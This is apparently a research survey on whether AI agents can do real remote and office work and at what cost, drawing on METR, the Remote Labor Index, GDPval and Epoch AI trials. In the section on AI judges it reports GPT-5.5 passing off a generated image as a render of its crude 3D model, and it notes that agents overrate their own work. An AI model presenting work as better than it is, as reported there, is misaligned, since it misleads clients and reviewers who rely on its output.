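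### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work, which includes that they involve no other people or agents, set loose limits on resources and punish mistakes little. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but the data were less robust and the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

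The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported mixed results on an open-ended engineering task. METR asked six models to speed up an already highly optimised training program, and only two made meaningful progress.

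AI companies have begun to publish internal records, which come closer to a direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Using OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

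OpenAI's four percentages suggest that Naam is right about the level, but that the slow growth may be specific to high reliability. If typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, fitting METR's type of curve to each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. These estimates are very rough because each curve has only two points. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But a 50% horizon of a little over two hours is still far short of a working week. If the gap is about seventeenfold, closing it would take about four doublings, or some sixteen months at the four-month rate.

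### Sudden surges or a rising tide?

METR's steep curves mean that a model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding over a fairly narrow range of task lengths. As the horizon lengthens, that range moves through one group of tasks after another. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) warns that AI could blindside workers if the whole economy behaved this way. The group's study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it does behave this way.

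Mertens and colleagues began with the tasks in O*NET, the US occupational database, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned 6,648 of these into 12,078 concrete examples, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours. They gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view the answer. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

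Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Task length made little difference. On the fitted curve, the chance of a usable answer falls from about 63% for a one-hour task to 53% for a 40-hour one. Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep in METR's original data, and with that slope the chance would have fallen to about 23%. They call METR's pattern a crashing wave and their own a rising tide, in which AI improves at short and long tasks together. Newer models had higher success rates by about the same amount at every length, whereas larger models of the same generation gained mainly on short tasks.

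The slope also affects how to interpret a doubling time. In this study, the task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 89 days. But the curve is so flat that doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, compared with roughly eight on METR's curve, so a tiny improvement in success rate is enough to double the task length. An alarmingly short doubling time can therefore accompany a gradual effect on work. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025.

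Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why the two curves differ so much. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed the slope of its curve, and errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to account for the gap. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks have definite right answers while theirs are open-ended. METR's focus on software can't explain the gap, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their own survey was almost the same as the overall slope.

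The survey format may be part of the answer. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers could run to no more than 700 words. A week of real work involves finding the right documents and noticing what doesn't fit, and the format removes most of that. Raters also saw only the final text, and someone who reads only a finished report can miss a mistake made days earlier that makes its figures wrong. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the limits of self-contained prompts, although they kept only examples that raters considered realistic, and most answers were well below the word limit. OpenAI's records also suggest that length matters a good deal more than the survey implies when agents have to do the whole job. In October, its agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours, while the survey's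 curve implies a drop of about two points.

Mertens and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continued, leading models would give just-sufficient answers to most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Near-perfect success at the level of an average worker might take until 2035. The newest models in the survey date from the third quarter of 2025, so the projection doesn't include gains made in 2026. For work better than an average employee's, the projected range for 2030 is 78% to 91%, and that standard is still below the work of a top practitioner.

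## How well do current systems do real computer-based jobs?

AI systems now score close to full marks on some of the hardest exams they have been given, but they still fail most of the freelance projects researchers have tested them on. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists mostly of projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Astra completed 20.8% of the projects to a standard a client would accept, according to the RLI leaderboard of 10 November 2026, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

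Mathematics problems suit the way developers train reasoning models because a program can check the answers. Clients, however, send photographs and incomplete instructions, and they reject work that looks amateurish even if it contains no identifiable error. Astra struggles with documents as well as with pictures and video. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts at GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents.

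### Where the freelance projects came from

The RLI is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They kept 43, excluding physical work such as local photography, work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

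They then advertised for freelancers in each category and bought samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited supplied 550 projects. The researchers also commissioned a few pieces and got permission to use some work they found online. They discarded projects that required conversations with a client or produced files they couldn't display, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories.

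Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. In one of the public examples, the client supplies photographs of a set of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another project, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, took 30 hours.

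The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few large jobs raise both averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The freelancers reported all these figures themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the reported hours correlate well with the prices, which makes them more believable. The average length also matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

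The mix of work is less representative. The index leans towards design, video, audio and architecture because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results. It leaves out customer service, tutoring and anything else that depends on talking to a client, so completing every project would not show that an AI system could do all remote work.

### What counts as acceptable work

An evaluator reads the brief, opens the input files and compares the AI's work with the freelancer's. They score the AI's work 1 if it is clearly worse and a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short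 of professional standards.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the results page from Scale AI's research arm, reports that three people evaluate each project independently and the majority decides, with 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because the agents at the time failed nearly every project. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that the best system succeeds on a large minority of projects.

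Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes a judge that researchers adjusted until its average for four older models matched the human verdicts. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

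One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how poor work can mislead a judge. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lack. Any test in which AI grades AI could have similar problems, particularly if newer models are better at making poor work look good.

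### From six projects to ninety-nine

When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Scale Labs sorted the failed projects by cause, and some had more than one. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, sometimes resembling a child's drawing. It was incomplete in 35.7%, for example because a video stopped early. Files were corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

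The test setup accounted for part of the gap. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software installed. They also couldn't use Photoshop or Fusion 360, which many designers rely on, because neither runs on Linux, the system the researchers had chosen. By the time the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, they had extended the time limit and added software, but the model still scored only 3.75%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have been due to a real lack of ability.

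| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the later increase also comes from better test conditions. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The budget rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The researchers also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. They found that this improved results because agents tend to overrate their own work. Better models still made a large difference. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 completed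 6.3% of projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%.

Welingelichte Kringen quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that the score doubles every three months. This matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. But the score can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%. The odds of success, meaning completed projects divided by failed ones, are a better basis for extending the trend because they have no upper limit. They rose about 27-fold, from 6:234 to 99:141. If they kept growing at that rate, the best system would be able to complete 90% of the projects by around August 2027.

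That date depends heavily on one model. If the best system in November had been Claude Opus 5.5, which came second by completing 21.3% of projects, the same calculation would have put 90% in about May 2028. Chance also matters because there are only 240 projects. Treating them as a random sample gives Fable 5.2's score a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and only ten projects separate second place from fifth. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining projects are just harder versions of those AI can already do.

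Some evidence casts doubt on this assumption. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was at least as successful on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything slightly more so. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and at playtesting a game in real time, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. These results are closer to the nearly flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found for written tasks than to METR's steep one. Some of the remaining projects may need an ability that current models largely lack, such as accurate hearing. Progress on those projects could be sudden or slow, and the overall trend is of little help in predicting which.

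Even Fable 5.2 failed 141 projects. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects have many files that must fit together, such as construction drawings or a 3D house that must be right from every side, and programming work often goes wrong too. AI does best at sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data. But this list of strengths is almost the same as the one Scale Labs published for the first agents, so it may no longer describe the newest ones well.

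The July deliverables show more concretely how a nearly good result fails. A client wanted an engagement ring remodelled with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 produced a much better version than earlier models had, but it rounded the prongs holding the stone so crudely that a jeweller would have considered the work unprofessional. A client who only wanted to see roughly how the ring would look might have been satisfied.

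### GDPval and the work of 44 occupations

The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's GDPval. From the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP), OpenAI picked 44 occupations that involve substantial digital work, including editors, compliance officers, property managers and social workers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

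In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective customer, using a spreadsheet of prices, and World Health Organization standards that the model has to find online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and say which they prefer or call it a tie. OpenAI treats winning or tying half the time as parity.

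Scores have risen quickly here too. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won or tied in 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3%, although small differences in grading could make that score not quite comparable.

Newer models don't always do better, though. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other instead of with people. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. The two models' results in mathematics would not have led anyone to expect this. Astra may have stopped working too soon, since it took 24 steps per task on average and Sol took 45.

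### Why one system can score 88% and 21%

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval but completed 21.3% of the RLI projects. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2, at 71% and 2.5%, although it ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval. In both tests, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and ties count in the AI's favour, so the scoring method can't explain most of the difference.

Task length probably isn't the main reason for the gap between GDPval and RLI scores. RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but within the RLI, longer projects aren't harder for AI. Results on a third test, APEX-Agents, also suggest that length isn't the main cause. Its 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law take an expert only about two hours each. In February 2026, the top score on it was 30%, far below the best score on GDPval, even though GDPval tasks take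 more than three times as long.

The type of output seems to matter more. Language models are much better at text than at images, video and 3D shapes, and GDPval mostly involves documents, while the RLI mostly doesn't. The first agents' few successes on the RLI support this explanation, because they included reports and data retrieval, which most resemble GDPval tasks.

An RLI project may also include many files that must be consistent. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each of ten files right, and mistakes occurred independently, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Clients would reject a set of architectural drawings with one wrong wall, while a GDPval judge might still prefer a report with one weak paragraph.

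GDPval is also tidier than most office work. The model gets only the files it needs, whereas APEX-Agents tasks come with duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. These extra files probably explain part of the low scores on APEX-Agents, but it is hard to tell how much, because APEX-Agents also refined its tasks to make them difficult for AI. RLI projects are as tidy as GDPval's. Brand and Burnham consider this realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business.

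GDPval scores may also be too high. Brand and Burnham could not find out how OpenAI encourages its judges to think like paying customers instead of reacting to superficial qualities. A tidy report can hide a serious mistake, as in the law firm's accounts. About 5% of the public tasks call for a forecast or analysis of a period that is now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened, but these tasks are too few to explain an 88% score.

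All three tests give the system a single set of instructions and then grade what it produces. People doing these jobs usually ask questions, show the client a draft and change direction in response. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if systems scored near-perfectly, the main effect would be that people delegate and check more and do less of the work themselves. On that view, GDPval is a good guide to how useful an assistant is but a poor guide to whether a firm could dismiss the person it assists.

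### Epoch AI tries to automate a job

One way around the limits of benchmarks is to give AI the tasks of a real job and see whether the person who does that job would use the results. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a staff writer tried this with three tasks, chosen to test planning, judgement and the use of ordinary software.

1. **Rebuild a web page.** The page lets visitors experiment with an economic model that has more than forty settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had access to the original page and the research paper. It quickly made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model, and some features were missing.
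2. **Write a newsletter article.** Claude Opus 4.5 received survey results and earlier articles as examples of style. Its draft left out some of the survey questions and offered explanations with no evidence for them. After about forty comments over two rounds, the writer still thought it would be easier to start again.
3. **Publish an article.** This means copying a finished text from Google Docs to the website and to Substack, a newsletter service, and takes the writer about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

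The agents were worst at the task that requires the least expertise. This fits METR's measurements. The writer cites a finding that time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to as little as three minutes. Nearly every office job includes some work of this kind, so a system that is excellent at analysis could still need a person to file the results.

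The trial was small. The writer spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, chose tasks that seemed hard for AI and judged the results alone. The trial is still useful because the writer made forecasts that others can check. They put AI's chances of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for rebuilding the web page, 5% for writing a good enough article and 10% for publishing one. They expected those chances to reach 50% by late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for publishing and around the start of 2029 for writing the article. They did not expect to lose their job once AI could do these tasks, because they would probably move on to work that AI still did badly.

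No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November test, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which is consistent with the low probabilities from February. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the models came, and Fable 5.2 had just completed 41% of the RLI projects.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its public launch, was much more impressed by it. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he says it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control an undocumented miniature keyboard and wrote six games for it. When he told it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first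 issues.

The tasks Mollick gave the model may explain part of his enthusiasm. He let it decide which games to write and which business to start, so it could choose things it does well. But an RLI client wants a specific ring, and Epoch AI wanted a page that gave the same numbers as its economic model. We would see both sets of results if the AI were excellent when it could choose the target but unreliable when someone else chose it. Mollick thinks the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

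### Which people do the tests compare AI with?

None of these results is a comparison with the best people in each field. The table lists the standard each test uses.

| Test | What the AI's work has to match | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | One freelancer's finished project | Experienced working professional |
| GDPval | One professional's document | Experienced working professional |
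| Survey by Mertens and colleagues | A manager's expectations | Just usable, average or above average, depending on the score |
| APEX-Accounting | Criteria from an expert's model answer | Close to the best, in one profession |
| Epoch AI's February trial | What one writer would use | Acceptable to one employer |
| Mollick's trials | One user's idea of expert work | Most experts |

FrontierMath doesn't fit in the table because its scores measure how many answers are correct, not how a model compares with people. Its problems are too hard for most mathematicians, so a score of 98% is strong evidence of exceptional ability, but only on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

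The RLI's freelancers are experienced, with an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork, but nothing indicates that they are among the best in their professions. Dividing the total price of the projects by the total hours gives about $21 an hour. Pay is a crude measure of quality on a website where people from poor and rich countries compete, but a company that wanted the best architect or animator it could find would expect to pay many times as much. The researchers' scale includes a rating for work that is better than the freelancer's, but the automation rate combines it with work that is only as good.

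A high win rate on GDPval is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose a system's work were always of the same quality, and it beat or matched a randomly chosen professional 88% of the time. It would be better than most professionals, but the top tenth might still beat it every time. A system that outdid every expert on 88% of tasks and failed completely on the rest would get the same score, though an employer would treat the two systems very differently.

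APEX-Accounting comes closest to measuring best-case human performance, but it covers a single profession, and nobody has reported a leading accountant's score on it. A test of computer-based work as a whole would need several top practitioners in each of many occupations to do the same projects as the AI, with enough time and their usual tools. Judges would have to compare the results without knowing who had produced them, and look closely enough to catch a fake rendering or a misclassified expense. Hiring such people for projects that take a week or more would be expensive, which may be why researchers have instead used work that somebody had already done.

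## Would AI do this work more cheaply than people?

The freelancers whose projects make up the Remote Labor Index charged a median of $200 per project. An AI system that could complete every project would still win little of the work if it cost $300 per project. The claim that AI will be far cheaper than people therefore needs its own evidence, which depends on the price being measured. Developers charge by the token, and researchers usually report the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. An employer pays for a finished task, including failed attempts and the time somebody spends checking the work. Token and benchmark prices have fallen enormously, but the price of a finished task also includes human labour, which better chips don't make cheaper.

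### Tokens

*EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain recordings, lists developers' prices from summer 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, cost $0.44 and $0.87. By November, OpenAI was charging $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that itemises the AI work behind it.

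An agent's bill is hard to predict from these prices. The agent resends the job's history to the model at each step, and developers give a large discount on text the model has already processed. In the coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured at low thinking effort, this repeated text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. The model's output was under 4% of the tokens and more than half of the cost. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, a million tokens in those proportions would cost about 70 cents.

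Epoch AI has estimated that the token price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that this trend doesn't account for reasoning models, which generate many more tokens than their predecessors. If a model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it uses twenty times as many, it costs twice as much to run.

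### Benchmark scores

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, avoids that problem by measuring the total cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. He finds that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example from the same research. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

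Costs may not keep falling this fast. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the research, the decline slowed from 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) to 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. On some of the benchmarks, costs hardly moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a more moderate fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests that included software engineering. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

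Over the same period, the best available performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. The price of getting last year's quality still falls sharply each year.

The first system to match top practitioners would presumably be a frontier model, and might cost more than a person doing the same work. If it cost ten times as much and its price then fell 13-fold a year, it would become cheaper than the person after 11 months. If the price fell fivefold a year, that would take 17 months. If prices for real work fall as fast as prices for exam questions, either delay is short compared with the uncertainty about when such a system will exist.

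### A finished task

Suppose a firm gives a task to an AI system, pays someone to check the result and, if it is wrong, has a person do the task from scratch. Let c be the cost of the run, v the cost of checking, p the probability of success and h the cost of the person doing the task. The expected cost is

c + v + (1 − p) × h

which is less than h only when

c + v < p × h

The table applies this to a task that a person would do for $400.

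| Run | Checking | Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100 | 50% | $320 |
| $20 | $100 | 25% | $420 |
| $0 | $100 | 25% | $400 |
| $20 | $50 | 25% | $370 |
| $20 | $100 | 90% | $160 |

With a $20 run and $100 of checking, AI saves money only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. At a 25% success rate, AI would only match the person's cost even if the run were free. Halving the cost of checking would save $50, and doubling the success rate would save $100. Falling token prices would save this firm little because tokens are already a small part of its costs.

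For the same reason, the cheapest model can cost more overall. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that a basic run costs an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. On a $400 task, using GPT-6 Astra recovers the extra cost if it raises the success rate by just over two percentage points.

Extra thinking can also be worth paying for. On one programming task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given the original problem description succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. If a person would charge $400 for the task, that improvement is worth up to $208 a run. Better-structured descriptions of the same problem raised success to 99.6%, so they helped about as much as extra thinking did. On most of the other tasks in the study, agents nearly always succeeded anyway, and extra thinking mainly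 added cost.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough test of the condition on paid work. Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of 15.8% in July, which makes p × h about $32 for a $200 project. A client who tried AI first on every project would therefore have lost money unless running the AI and checking its work cost less than $32 in total. Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% in November raised that limit to about $83. A client who sends AI only the kinds of work it usually gets right, such as logos and sound effects, could do considerably better.

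The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If one in ten bad results gets through and causes $4,000 of damage, the expected cost in the table's first row rises from $320 to $500, more than the person charges. In the accounting test, someone quickly checking the law firm's accounts would have approved the wrong answer. People make costly mistakes too, and a failed draft may save some of the work of redoing the task, so the formula can also make AI look too expensive compared with a person.

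If a computer can check the work, the agent can try again after a failure. If each attempt costs $20 and has an independent 25% chance of success, the agent needs four attempts on average, for a total of $80. Often the attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

### Open problems in mathematics

Some work is expensive for AI even when checking the result costs almost nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a program could check it.

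In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two. The successful runs cost $218 and $247, but all of Astra's attempts together cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five problems solved for over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. No successful run cost more than $1,384. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved.

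Even the lower figure of $10,000 is 25 million times the cost of answering a routine exam question, which is $0.0004 on GPQA Diamond. The newest models spend many hours on each attempt at a hard problem, and most attempts fail. Which problems are worth attempting is also hard to predict. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, but solved two others in only one attempt out of three.

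These figures are higher than the cost of the mathematics itself, because a Lean proof can be far longer than one written for people. A different OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A price of $44,000 may also be reasonable, because Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and a mathematician could spend years on one without success.

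Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. This count doesn't show how much the solutions cost. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much compute they used.

### Do high costs persist?

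In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether AI's hourly cost is rising as it becomes able to do longer tasks. He divides the cost of running a model by the time a person would need for the same task. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could do, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person would.

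According to Epoch AI's summary, Ord also expects the burden to last because reinforcement learning improves models largely by helping them use longer outputs productively, and users pay for those outputs every time. His main evidence on reinforcement learning is a pair of charts OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more compute at run time raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from extra run-time compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

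Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first, but expects the cost of any given ability to fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, run models more efficiently and teach them to reason more concisely. For example, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Allowing for the newer model's higher token price, the cost fell threefold in eight months. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, an AI can perfectly rebuild the web page for Epoch's economic model, but doing so costs $50,000. If that cost fell tenfold a year, it would be $500 after two years.

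It also gives little weight to the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and later training methods have probably become more efficient. But it gives several reasons why its own trend might mislead. Models may need some minimum size to work well as agents. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so real work may get cheaper more slowly than test scores suggest.

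A run can cost more because the user pays for extra compute on the same task, or because the task is larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse the two. If an agent spends three times as much on a task that would take a person three times as long, it is no less competitive with the person on cost. In a reply to Ord, Redwood found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each frontier model's 50% time horizon had not increased. Even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

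Ord describes the cost of a new model's hardest tasks, while Epoch AI describes what the same ability costs later, so both can be right. Redwood Research's comparison is the most directly relevant to jobs, and it is evidence against cost being a lasting burden, at least for METR's mostly software tasks at a 50% success rate. But it leaves out the cost of checking. At 1/32 of the human cost, a run on the $400 task would cost $12.50, an eighth of the $100 spent on checking.

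### How many AI workers could the chips run?

Even if each run is cheap, the number of chips limits how many agents can work at once. Epoch AI calculated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips together could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model. As a first estimate, that is enough for 200 million agents if each writes 100 tokens a second without pausing.

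This assumes that nobody uses the chips for anything else, such as training, and that requests are short, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An agent partway through an office job may have a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which takes up memory on the chip and leaves room for fewer agents. Frontier models may also need more hardware than Kimi K2.6.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead estimate the number of AI agents from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They use actual and projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could exist, then combine that number with data on how much agent work each chip can support. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier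 models, or billions on efficient open models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so those on frontier models could work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people on 40-hour weeks.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a worker. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for OpenAI alone, would have been about 500 times smaller if it had assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, at 10^15 operations a second. The *Compute Forecast* from the AI 2027 scenario counts speed separately from the number of copies, and projects that a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. These figures don't predict how many people will lose their jobs, because an agent that fails at a task uses as much hardware as one that succeeds, and current systems can't do everything a worker does, however many of them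 run.

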